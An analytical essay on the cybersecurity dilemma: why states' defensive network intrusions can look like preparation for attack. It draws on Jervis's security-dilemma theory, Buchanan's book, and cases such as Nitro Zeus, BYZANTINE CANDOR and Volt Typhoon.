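# The cybersecurity dilemma: why defensive intrusions look like preparation for attack

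## The security dilemma and the kinds of network intrusion

The cybersecurity dilemma can arise when a government breaks into a rival state's computer networks to protect itself. The intrusion may alarm the rival as much as preparation for an attack would, and the rival may respond in ways that leave both states less safe. The name comes from Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, which builds on the security dilemma, an older idea that scholars of international relations have used since the 1950s to explain arms races and wars between states that wanted neither.

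The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". His *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) starts from groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition theorists call anarchy. Each group must worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. The others then feel less safe, prepare for the worst and gather power too. This "vicious circle", as Herz called it, can start without any aggressor.

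The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea, which he called "Hobbesian fear", at the same time in *History and Human Relations* (1951). According to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, a 2008 article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome the mutual suspicion behind that fear. Herz disagreed with him about whether adversaries could come to understand each other's fear. If Butterfield was right, explaining the dilemma to the people caught in it will do little good.

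### Jervis and the stag hunt

Most later writers take their version of the security dilemma from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observed that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that size could also raid a neighbour's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies. A government's good intentions could only partly reassure other states, because it could not bind its successors to them.

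Jervis set out the logic with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit. Jervis ranked the outcomes for states in the same order: mutual restraint is best, followed by arming while the other side does not, then an arms race, and finally holding back while the other side arms. He found officials reasoning in much the same way. In a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, the writer weighed what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

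The same ranking applies to two states deciding whether to intrude into each other's networks. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order comes from Jervis. State A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B refrains | B intrudes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A intrudes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will refrain. If A refrains, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 4*p*. If A intrudes, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, for an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Refraining is at least as good as intruding when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

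A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to refrain expects a payoff of 2.4 from refraining and 2.6 from intruding, so it intrudes. If the rival reasons the same way, both intrude and each gets 2, even though both wanted the outcome worth 4 and each thought the other would probably refrain.

Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and the arithmetic supports this. If a state's networks are robust enough that refraining alone does it less harm, raising its payoff in that case from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the rival could use its access to black out the country, lowering that payoff from 0 to −2, the threshold rises to 4/5, so a vulnerable state needs far more trust in its rival before holding back is the better choice.

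The example makes the large assumption that each state prefers mutual restraint to spying on a rival that holds back. If a government values the gain from such spying at 5 instead of 3, intruding is its better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Much ordinary espionage is probably closer to that. Jervis thought that states could still come to cooperate in such a game if they expected to play it repeatedly, but the stag hunt is the game in which both states want mutual restraint most and can still fail to reach it.

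### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

Jervis then asked when one state's gain in security reduces another's. His answer depends on two variables, the offence-defence balance and distinguishability.

In Jervis's definition, the offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. In peacetime, if it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack, rivals will race to arm. In a crisis, if a given force does better by striking first than by absorbing a blow, each side has reason to strike before the other does. What leaders believe about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, most leaders had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that attacking works, and they planned accordingly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Buchanan's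 argument also relies on what leaders believe about the balance, since scholars dispute what the true balance in hacking is.

Distinguishability concerns whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. A line of forts with fixed guns cannot be used to occupy a neighbour's land, whereas heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are most useful to a state that wants to break through such a line. Jervis argued that a defensive advantage only eases the dilemma, but that a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces comes close to abolishing it, because peaceful states can then recognise each other and will have warning when a state begins to arm for conquest. He conceded that many weapons are hard to classify this way, and quoted the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who thought a weapon offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are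 looking at".

One of Jervis's nuclear examples resembles the problem of hacking for defence. A state can reassure a rival by forgoing the means to hunt the rival's missile submarines, which guarantee that the rival can retaliate. But the state also has its own submarines to protect, so it may want to research submarine hunting only to learn what the rival could do to them. The rival will have trouble telling that research from preparation to attack.

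Combining the variables gave Jervis four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous" | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | "Doubly stable" |

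In the "doubly dangerous" world, offensive and defensive postures look alike, so a state cannot arm for its own protection without menacing others, and nobody can infer its aims from what it buys. The offence also has the advantage, so protection by defence alone is very hard to achieve, and attacking becomes the best way for a state to keep what it has. Even a state that wants nothing from its neighbours will then act like an aggressor, and a crisis can turn into a war because each side fears letting the other strike first. Jervis knew of no case that fitted this description completely, but he thought Europe before the First World War resembled it. He judged that most periods of history came closer to the world in which postures look alike but the defence has the advantage.

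Later scholars have questioned how much the two variables can explain. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a defensive advantage can hinder reassurance because it encourages all states to adopt defensive capabilities, so a state has to make large concessions to show that its motives are benign. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the approach more thoroughly, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, better ways of telling defence from offence would not free great powers from the dilemma, in computer networks or elsewhere.

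### Entry, and what the intruder does next

Jervis wrote about ships, forts and missiles. Applying his argument to networks requires a few terms, and usage in this field is inconsistent. The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) warns that some writers use "cyberattack" for any hostile act against a computer, including data theft, while others reserve it for acts that disrupt or damage.

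An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, whatever its purpose. Cyber espionage is an intrusion to copy or observe information without disturbing the system. A cyber attack alters, disrupts or destroys data, systems or the machinery they run. Persistence is access that an intruder keeps over time, and pre-positioning is gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to attack it later.

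Espionage and attack begin in the same way. The Council compares the intruder to a burglar who has to reach a filing cabinet and pick its lock. Once the drawer is open, he can copy the papers and leave the originals, slip in forged pages, or pour ink over everything. The owner cannot tell from the way he picked the lock which of these he intended. A hacker likewise needs a route to the target and a vulnerability, meaning a flaw or a careless setting that lets him in. Whether the operation is espionage or attack depends on the payload, usually a malicious program, that he delivers once inside.

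This helps the victim less than it might because payloads are hard to interpret. The Council notes that the two kinds of operation may look much alike to the victim until investigators have worked out what the program does. At first, the program may only survey the system and fetch further software, and its owner can update it remotely. An investigator who takes such a program apart learns what it could do when it was discovered, but little about what its owner might have sent next.

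In the physical world, governments can usually tell spying from preparation for attack. *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack* (Brown, 2015) points out that a spy carries a sidearm at most and works alone or in a small group, while soldiers come in larger numbers with heavier weapons. In networks, spies and war planners both benefit from entering as many systems as possible, perhaps thousands, so neither the tools nor the number of entries reveals the purpose.

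Brown places pre-positioning in a separate category between espionage and attack. His example is malware that lets its controller log on with an administrator's privileges, which allow an intruder to read and copy files but also to delete them or physically damage the system. Brown suggests that an observer could see planting such a tool as equivalent to planting explosives for later use. He also notes that spying itself often involves some harm to the machine, since the spy may have to weaken its anti-virus software or install a back door, so observing a system and altering it are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions.

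According to Brown, international law does not regulate espionage, and states generally tolerate it from one another. The UN Charter, however, prohibits the use of force. The same foothold in a network could therefore be routine intelligence work or preparation for something unlawful.

### Buchanan's claims and Lindsay's distinction

Under Buchanan's definition of the cybersecurity dilemma, states sometimes break into each other's strategically important networks for the sake of their own cybersecurity. In doing so they threaten the security of the states they enter, often unintentionally, which risks escalation and undermines stability. Rebecca Slayton quotes this definition in her review of his book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, which is part of a roundtable of the same title (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018).

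Slayton found this too narrow. She argued that the United States and Israel entered the networks of Iran's enrichment plants to keep Israel safe from an Iranian bomb, not to protect their own computers. Chinese industrial espionage serves economic and sometimes military gain. Her objection means that the dilemma, strictly defined, explains fewer intrusions. It does not address how a target will react to intrusions that really are defensive, and Buchanan's argument depends on that reaction.

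The argument rests on three claims, which Buchanan summarised for general readers when the book appeared. First, a state that wants to be able to do serious, targeted damage through a network usually has to gain access long before it would attack. Second, a state that wants only to defend itself also benefits from intruding into a rival's network, because it can learn of operations while the rival is still planning them. Third, a state that discovers an intrusion into one of its important networks will find it threatening, whatever the intruder intended.

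Together, these claims give each side a reason to enter the other's networks and a reason to fear intrusion into its own. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, identifies another difference from the older dilemma. Rivals traditionally had reliable information about each other's forces, even when they doubted each other's intentions. In cyberspace, they often lack reliable information about either. A government knows that its rival has offensive tools but has little idea how potent they are or what they are meant to target, and Kello sees intrusion as the only workable way to find out.

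This looks like Jervis's "doubly dangerous" world, at least where leaders believe that the offence has the advantage. Jon Lindsay, who also contributed to the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, pointed out that the parallel is not exact. Jervis was concerned with telling offence from defence, while a government that finds an intruder in its network has to tell intelligence collection from disruption. Lindsay called this a related but distinct problem, and one older than computers, since a human agent can be a spy one day and a saboteur the next. He agreed that it is particularly acute in networks.

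Both collection and disruption can serve either defense or attack. An intruder who only collects information may be studying a rival's hackers to keep them out, or choosing targets for a war. An intruder who disrupts systems may be causing a blackout, or disabling the server the rival's hackers work from. So even a government that could establish that an intruder had only copied files would still have to guess why, and whether the intruder would stop there.

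## Why an attack needs access long in advance

Buchanan's first claim is that targeted damage requires early access, because an attack takes a lot of preparation. His book divides an intrusion into eight stages: choosing a target, developing the tools, obtaining authorisation, entering, establishing remote control, moving through the network, activating the payload and confirming the result.

### The stages of an intrusion

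Suppose a military planner wants to be able to cut the electricity to a rival's naval base on the first night of a war. To choose the target, the planner has to find out what the base's supply depends on, which may be a substation owned by a civilian utility. Developers have to find a flaw in the systems the utility uses and write software to exploit it. Searching for a flaw that nobody else knows about can take a long time and may fail. Authorisation also takes time, because officials have to weigh the legal and diplomatic risks, and other agencies may have their own operations in the same network to protect.

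The intruder first gains entry to one computer, which is rarely the one he needs to reach. He then needs to control it remotely, sending instructions and receiving information without the owner noticing. Next he moves through the network towards the machines that run the substation, working out the layout as he goes. If the utility keeps those machines off the internet, this stage may be the slowest. Activating the payload may take only seconds. The attacker must then confirm that it worked, because a commander sending aircraft over the base in the dark needs to know that the lights are out.

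As Buchanan explained in his summary of the book, tailoring a capability usually requires access to the target first, then reconnaissance to guide the developers, and sometimes trials on a replica of the system. The planner's hackers therefore have to get into the utility once to find out what to build, then keep or regain that access to deliver it.

Attackers need access long in advance because control systems differ from plant to plant. Engineers configure each one for its own machinery, and a command that opens a circuit breaker at one substation may do nothing at another. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article Buchanan co-wrote about a possible crisis between the United States and China, preparation also determines how long the effects last and how well the attacker can limit unintended ones. The attacker also has to anticipate how defenders will respond, because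 a blackout that engineers can reverse by hand in ten minutes is of little military use.

The article's best evidence is the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. By 2020, it was one of only two publicly known cases in which hackers had cut the power to hundreds of thousands of people. The article quotes a detailed review of the attack, which ranked the attackers' "long-term reconnaissance operations" above their tools and their expertise. Months or years of espionage also preceded Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its code would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges.

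### What a crude attack needs

Some attacks don't require access to the target's network. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website with traffic from outside until it stops working. Iranian hackers did this to American banks in 2012, with little lasting effect.

Wiping attacks need access but not much understanding of the target, because deleting files works in much the same way at an oil company as at a film studio. In August 2012, according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace, a virus erased three-quarters of the corporate computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and left an image of a burning American flag. American officials blamed Iran. Iranian hackers also attacked the Sands casino company, and North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures. Buchanan classes all three as basic attacks, less damaging than tailored ones, and points out that none of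 them required more access than a defensive intrusion would. A state that has entered a network only to protect itself may therefore already have the access needed to wipe that network's computers.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that in all three of these attacks, the hackers spent months inside the company before they struck. Someone who wants to erase thousands of computers at once still has to reach them, but doesn't have to study particular machinery or build a payload to fit it. Crude attacks can also be very expensive for the victims. Reported damage from NotPetya, a Russian operation that destroyed data in many countries, exceeded $10 billion.

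Planners cannot control a wiping attack precisely enough to turn off the power to one base for one night. A government that wants an option it can limit, and perhaps reverse, needs a tailored attack, which takes long preparation.

### Entering before the decision

A state may need many years to design, build and test a missile, but it can do all of this on its own territory. The crew can choose the aim point late, and the missile will still work against a different enemy. Missiles also require reconnaissance, though satellites can supply much of it. For a tailored cyber attack, much of the work takes place inside the rival's network, and the result is hard to use against anyone else. Kello says that a state that puts this work off risks finding its arsenal empty when a conflict comes. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* concludes that starting once a crisis has begun is almost certainly too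 late.

Even a government with no wish to attack needs access in advance if it wants to deter a rival by threatening retaliation, or just to have a usable contingency plan. Unlike a nuclear deterrent, which a country can keep at home, a cyber deterrent has to be inside the rival's computers.

Buchanan's book gives two further reasons to enter early. First, an intruder can stop after any stage and wait, whereas an army that has begun to move is harder to hold back. Buchanan describes this as a lack of momentum between the stages. Second, code and experience from one intrusion make the next one easier, so a state that starts late falls behind.

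American policy reflects the same reasoning. President Obama signed the secret directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* in 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked it the following year. The directive warns that offensive capabilities may require "considerable time and effort" where access and tools do not already exist. It orders agencies to identify potential targets and to establish and maintain capabilities for use against them.

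The directive requires the president's specific approval for any operation, including spying, that is reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious retaliation. An intrusion that officials don't expect to have such consequences can go ahead without that approval, so hackers may have access long before a president considers an attack. The directive also counts gathering "information that can be used for future operations" as intelligence collection, so mapping a system for a later attack can count as espionage under its terms.

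The American military calls this preparatory work "operational preparation of the environment". The military's 2010 definition of the term covers finding a system's weaknesses and securing future access to it. After the Trump administration loosened the rules in 2018, Vincent Stewart, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, said that changes in the law had allowed the command to do this preparation much more widely against America's competitors.

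Chinese military writers have reached similar conclusions. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites a 2015 book by writers at Chinese military institutes, who held that an attack with significant effects needs ample preparation beforehand and that commanders cannot simply decide on one when the situation requires it. In 2016, an unnamed expert at China's Academy of Military Science applied this to deterrence, recommending sustained reconnaissance in peacetime and back doors left in place for later use. These texts are older and less authoritative than the American documents, but they fit the account in Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, which says that Volt Typhoon and related Chinese intrusions are meant to hold American infrastructure at risk in a crisis.

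### Nitro Zeus

Nitro Zeus was an American plan for a cyberattack on Iran. Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* made it public in February 2016. For the New York Times report *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, Mazzetti and Sanger (2016) confirmed the outline through their own interviews. BuzzFeed News' *U.S. Hacked Into Iran's Critical Civilian Infrastructure For Massive Cyberattack* drew on an advance viewing of the film and its research notes. The two reports are therefore only partly independent. American officials declined to comment on the record, so the story rests on anonymous sources.

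According to Mazetti and Sanger, the plan began under President George W. Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010, when Obama's aides thought he had no credible military plan for Iran. They feared that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting. If diplomacy failed and war followed, Cyber Command was to disable Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid. BuzzFeed News adds transport. The film's anonymous narrator, quoted in Blum's *Iranian Official Reveals ‘Uncovering’ of Major US Cyber-Attack Plot* (2016), also names the financial system.

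Kello's account of Buchanan's book lists Fordo, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, as one of the targets of Nitro Zeus. Mazzetti and Sanger describe a separate and much narrower plan for Fordo, in which intelligence agencies would insert a program to destroy the circuitry that powered and controlled the centrifuges. The president could have ordered that operation in peacetime as a covert action, while Nitro Zeus was a plan for war. An Iranian investigator who found an American implant could not easily have known which plan it belonged to, if either.

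The NSA's hackers had to enter a vast number of Iranian networks and stay there. The implants they left could monitor Iranian activity and, if Obama gave the order, attack. BuzzFeed News reports that there were hundreds of thousands of implants, and that operators went back almost every night to check that each access point still worked and that the attack code would not interfere with other software. The accounts agree that the Americans already had access to the networks, but differ on the scale of the effort. Mazzetti and Sanger report thousands of personnel and tens of millions of dollars, while BuzzFeed News reports hundreds of personnel and hundreds of millions of dollars. The NSA source in the film, quoted in Business Insider's *The US could have destroyed Iran's entire infrastructure*, thought the cost might even have run to billions.

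All this early access made a tailored attack possible, but the planners could not rely on it to be precise because they had only a sketchy idea of how Iran's networks connected to one another. One of the film's sources warned that an attack on part of the grid could black out the whole country.

Obama wanted the implants in Iran's air-defence network to provide an alternative to full-scale war, and he hoped not to need it. But if Iranian technicians had found the implants in 2012, they would have had reason to fear an imminent raid. Iran had recently lost centrifuges to sabotage, someone was assassinating its nuclear scientists, and Israel appeared to be preparing an air strike. An attacker would want to blind the air defences just before such a strike, so the implants would have fitted an imminent raid at least as well as a contingency plan. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the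 Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan asked whether Iran would have recognised a deterrent for later use or feared an attack and escalated. Even an accurate reading might not have calmed the Iranians much, because the implants were there to enable an attack and Iran could not have known when the order might come.

None of these reports describes Iran discovering the access at the time, but Iranian officials did react to the publicity. In December 2016, Alireza Karimi of Iran's Civil Defence Organisation told a conference that the United States had launched a project called Nitro Zeus to attack Iranian defence and telecommunications systems. He spoke as though it were under way, although Mazzetti and Sanger had reported that the Americans shelved it after the 2015 nuclear deal. As Blum points out, he did not mention that the information came from a film. His speech is weak evidence of what Iran's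 leaders believed, especially as officials were then issuing threats over the future of the deal.

Still, Iran had little reason to be reassured that the plan had been "shelved." Lin (2016), in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, doubted that the United States had told Iran where the implants were. He thought it more likely that the Americans had erased them, and most likely that they had left them in place. A government can drop a plan but keep its access, and its rival has no reliable way to check.

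### How access decays

The nightly checks in Iran would have been pointless if access, once gained, were secure. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Slayton disputed Buchanan's claim that an intruder can wait indefinitely. Access to systems that are not connected to the internet is hard to gain and hard to keep. The longer an intruder waits, the more likely the owner is to discover him. The owner may also fix a known flaw or replace old equipment at any time, and the intruder's tools may then stop working. Buchanan's published reply answered Slayton's criticism about the offence-defence balance but not her objection about waiting.

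Slayton's objection does not refute the case for early entry, because reconnaissance and tailoring still take just as long, but it does mean that entering once is not enough. Suppose each foothold in a network has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month. Its chance of surviving a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. If footholds fail independently and the intruder does not replace them, the intruder needs seven to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one still works at the end of the year.

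Each extra foothold gives the network's owner another chance to detect the intruder. If the intruder replaces the footholds it loses, the owner may keep finding new intrusions even in years when the intruder's plans have not changed, and could mistake routine upkeep of an old contingency plan for a build-up.

Decay also affects the decision to attack. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled when a state should use a "cyber resource", such as a flaw unknown to the software's maker, if using it now may prevent its use later. They rate a resource by its stealth, the chance that it stays undiscovered if used, and its persistence, here the chance that it stays undiscovered if not used. Threatpost, a security news site, reports that their benchmark for stealth was 312 days, the average duration of an attack through such a flaw. A state does better by saving the resource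 until the stakes are high, but if it waits too long, someone may find and fix the flaw. Iliev concluded in the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* that the less persistent a resource is, the sooner its owner should use it.

A simpler calculation shows what this could mean in a crisis. Let *q* be the probability that war is coming whatever the intruder does, and *r* the probability that its access will survive until the war starts. The access is worth *G* if the intruder uses it in the war. Striking now also yields *G* if war was coming anyway, but it costs *C* if the strike starts a war that the two sides would otherwise have avoided. Striking now has an expected value of *qG* − (1 − *q*)*C*, and waiting has an expected value of *qrG*. Striking is the better choice when

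*q* > *C* / (*C* + *G*(1 − *r*)).

If *G* is 10, *C* is 8 and the access has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the intruder should strike early only if it thinks war is more than 89 per cent likely. If the chance of survival falls to 30 per cent, the threshold drops to 53 per cent. An intruder that thinks war is 60 per cent likely would wait in the first case and attack in the second. If it were certain of keeping its access, it would have no reason in this model to strike early.

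Durable access is therefore less dangerous in a crisis, in this one respect, than access the intruder expects to lose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* predicts that governments will step up their network defences in a crisis, which makes them more likely to find intruders. But an intruder that notices the search will lower its estimate of *r*, and may act before it is found.

Lindsay's review in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues gives a reason for the intruder to hold back. A failed attack reveals methods that the intruder also uses for spying, which ends any spying that relied on them. A skilled attacker will also doubt that its attack will work. The risk of revealing its methods raises *C* and the doubt lowers *G*, so both favour waiting. That risk matters much less when the defenders are close to finding the intruder, because the intruder is then about to lose its view of the network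 whether it attacks or not.

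## Why defence leads states into rival networks

Buchanan's second claim is that even a state with no plans to attack has good reason to break into a rival's networks. A defender that watches only its own network won't see a hostile operation until it arrives, and may not recognise it even then. The rival's hackers prepare the operation on their own computers, which hold their tools, the addresses of the servers they work through and often notes on their next targets. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said governments guard such capabilities closely because they are "very easy to defend against" once an opponent knows much about them.

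### What a defender can do with the information

Buchanan's book describes how each discovery helps the defender. Hackers use control servers to send commands to the machines they have broken into. A defender that knows the addresses of those servers can block traffic to and from them. It can also search its own past traffic for the addresses, and any computer that has communicated with one probably has an intruder in it. From copies of the hackers' code, analysts extract "indicators of compromise", meaning traces such as a file name or a distinctive string of code, and scan their own networks for them.

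A defender who learns whom the rival plans to target, and how, can warn those people and strengthen their systems before the first attempt. The most valuable find is probably a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The defender can report it to the maker and take the most exposed machines offline until the maker issues a patch. Hackers can replace a blocked server within minutes, but a patch closes the flaw on every machine whose owner installs it. However, a government that finds a zero-day in a rival's toolkit may be tempted to keep quiet and use it.

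The NSA wanted to learn of attacks while the rival's programmers were still writing the code. A slide in Der Spiegel's *Analysis of Chinese methods and performed actions* (2015), a set of leaked NSA documents, describes the intended sequence, in which the agency learns the adversary's intentions from intercepted communications, builds a tailored countermeasure, and installs it before the adversary strikes. According to Buchanan, an automated system on the networks the NSA protects can then block the incoming traffic, slow it down, or let the intruders believe that they have succeeded when they never reached the target. By 2011, the NSA was using the system against 28 major categories of threat. In one case, its defenders learned in advance of a Chinese attempt against four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and stopped it. It is not clear whether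 they learned of it by hacking or by watching traffic.

### BYZANTINE CANDOR

The best-documented defensive intrusion is an American operation against Chinese hackers, revealed by Snowden's leak. In the mid-2000s, the NSA began using the codename BYZANTINE HADES for Chinese intrusions into American networks. The agency counted at least 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems, and estimated that assessing the damage and rebuilding networks had cost more than $100 million. It called one group of these hackers BYZANTINE CANDOR. The Washington Free Beacon, reporting on the leaked files, said the group was interested in the Defense Department, commercial oil deals, and current geopolitical and economic events.

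The operation began when defenders at the NSA's Threat Operations Center, who wanted "actionable intelligence" on the group, asked for help from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that carries out the agency's own intrusions. TAO broke into infrastructure that the Chinese operators used as relays and watched them work from there. It then traced them to their base and entered five of the computers they used to launch operations. The Washington Free Beacon reports a late October 2009 intrusion, apparently part of the same effort, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) belonging to hackers linked to China's counterpart to the NSA, the Third Department of the Chinese military's General Staff.

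On the five computers, the Americans found material on the group's future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials and information on employees of the government and its contractors. They also found source code, new tools and details of the exploits the group was using. Buchanan judges that this information, once it reached the defenders and their automated systems, was enough to guide and improve American defences. The number of intrusions it stopped is not public, and the documents are the NSA's own account of its success. Still, the second step clearly yielded information that the relays could not have provided, because people the hackers had not yet approached had received no hostile traffic to observe.

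US Cyber Command has since adopted a doctrine called "persistent engagement", under which it operates continuously against rivals' hackers outside American networks.

### The same access seen from Beijing

A Chinese security officer who found the American implant on one of the five computers would have known that the intruder could read the unit's code and target lists. He would also have had to assume that the intruder could alter or delete the code, or move into other systems of the Third Department. He could not have learned from the implant that the request had come from the NSA's defenders.

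TAO's record would have made a defensive explanation harder to believe. According to ChinaFile's *Inside the NSA's Ultra-Secret China Hacking Group*, the unit had been penetrating Chinese computer and telecommunications systems for almost 15 years, and had produced some of the best intelligence available on events inside China. The leaked files also describe the NSA tapping into foreign intelligence services to take what they had stolen from others, so the Americans might have been after intelligence that China had stolen. A draft NSA data sheet on a programme called SENTRY EAGLE refers to combining the agency's abilities with those of the military's network-warfare command "in the defense of America's cyberspace". That wording might reassure an American official, but a Chinese officer would notice that whatever the NSA learned could reach the people who would carry out an attack.

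Even a purely defensive operation would have done China some harm. Some Chinese military writers want back doors in rival networks as a deterrent, and an adversary who knows the tools and targets can shut those back doors in a crisis. A countermeasure that makes a failed operation look successful is worse still, because a commander who learns of it can no longer be sure which options work. Similarly, in Jervis's example of missile submarines, the better one state protects itself against them, the less the other can rely on them as a deterrent.

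China's public response reveals little about how its officials interpreted the intrusion. In January 2015, Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei dismissed the "so-called evidence" in the leaked files, but he was responding to the charge that China had stolen secrets about the F-35 fighter.

### Whether defence requires intrusion

Kello sees intrusion as the only workable way to learn a rival's cyber capabilities. Buchanan makes a more careful claim, which Slayton quotes in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, that "fully maximizing network security necessitates intrusion". This implies that a state can defend itself without intruding, but not as well.

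Buchanan gives a reason to think the United States would lose less than other states by holding back from intrusions. Its partnerships with some of the most important telecommunications companies let it collect passively, copying traffic as it crosses the internet's core routers without entering the computers at either end. Canada's signals intelligence agency has more than 200 sensors around the world that track known threats and look for unknown ones. Buchanan concludes that the United States and its partners probably depend less on breaking into networks than other states do. If so, states that can't collect as much passively have more reason to intrude, especially America's rivals.

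Passive collection can also involve intrusion. In his reply to the roundtable, Buchanan notes that the United States has compromised telecommunications networks overseas, and that its position in these networks helps it deliver malicious code as well as gather secrets.

An observer can learn a lot from traffic alone. Lumen, an American telecommunications company, runs part of the internet's backbone, and its research team, Black Lotus Labs, looks for hackers in the traffic. Lumen (2023) announced that it had spotted the KV-botnet, a hidden network of hijacked office and home routers, traced it to its control servers and blocked them across its own network. The botnet's users included the Chinese group Volt Typhoon.

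In October 2026, Lumen described another Volt Typhoon relay network, which it calls Silent Train. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network*, a session started from a rented server outside the United States, passed through hacked devices abroad and left through a hacked device in the United States, so the traffic looked local to the victim. Sometimes six hops separated the operator from the victim. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that sessions averaged about four hours and that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes. A blocklist of the network's addresses would therefore have been out of date almost as soon as anyone compiled it.

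Lumen looked for patterns of behaviour instead. It explains that a new server has no reputation, but analysts can still study how it communicates, how quickly its owners abandon it and how they adapt when someone blocks part of their network. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that the work often felt like "a wild goose chase" until his team found a reproducible pattern. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that the individual devices changed constantly but each model kept its role. Modems from the Brazilian firm Intelbras served only as relays, while Netgear Orbi routers and FortiGate firewalls were the last hop before the victim.

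Over three years, Lumen's monitoring led to hundreds of warnings to victims and helped uncover at least four zero-days. This gave Lumen much of what a defensive intrusion is supposed to provide, and none of these accounts describes it breaking into the operators' computers. Lumen sells security services, and Slayton cautions that such companies profit from anxiety about intrusions. But Lumen is not the only source of evidence, because Cisco's researchers published findings on the same day about a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train.

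The main weakness of this method is timing, since Lumen found the flaws because hackers were already exploiting them. ITPro's *Volt Typhoon is wreaking havoc again* reports that when Lumen discovered in 2024 that hackers were exploiting a flaw in Versa Director, a program for managing large networks, the hackers had already used it to get into four American internet providers. The NSA, by contrast, had the names of people the Chinese group had yet to target.

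Traffic also reveals little about what intruders do once inside. Evidence that Volt Typhoon had stolen passwords and erased logs came from later analysis with partners, and Lumen's researchers could not always tell whether the hackers had used a known flaw or a new one. Horka warned against treating the findings as "a complete census" of the group's activity. Lumen inferred from who the victims were and where they were located that the group was preparing for a crisis in the Indo-Pacific.

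Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same limit. The security firm Team Cymru watched 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to the AI company Anthropic and receive about 1.4 gigabytes back. An automated campaign to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models could have produced that volume, but Team Cymru could not tell whether one had, because it could not read the prompts or the answers.

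Defenders can also learn about hackers without breaking into their systems. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes how Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu, two researchers at Dakota State University, searched an archive of publicly readable web folders for a file name that Chinese hackers had used before. One match led them to several more servers, which held a password-stealing tool and exploits, and they watched for about a month as the servers neared full operation. They got some advance warning, but only because the operators had been careless. A government can also seize a rival's equipment if it is under its courts' jurisdiction. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that American officials took over three domains in 2026, which cut a Chinese group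 off from its main hacking platforms.

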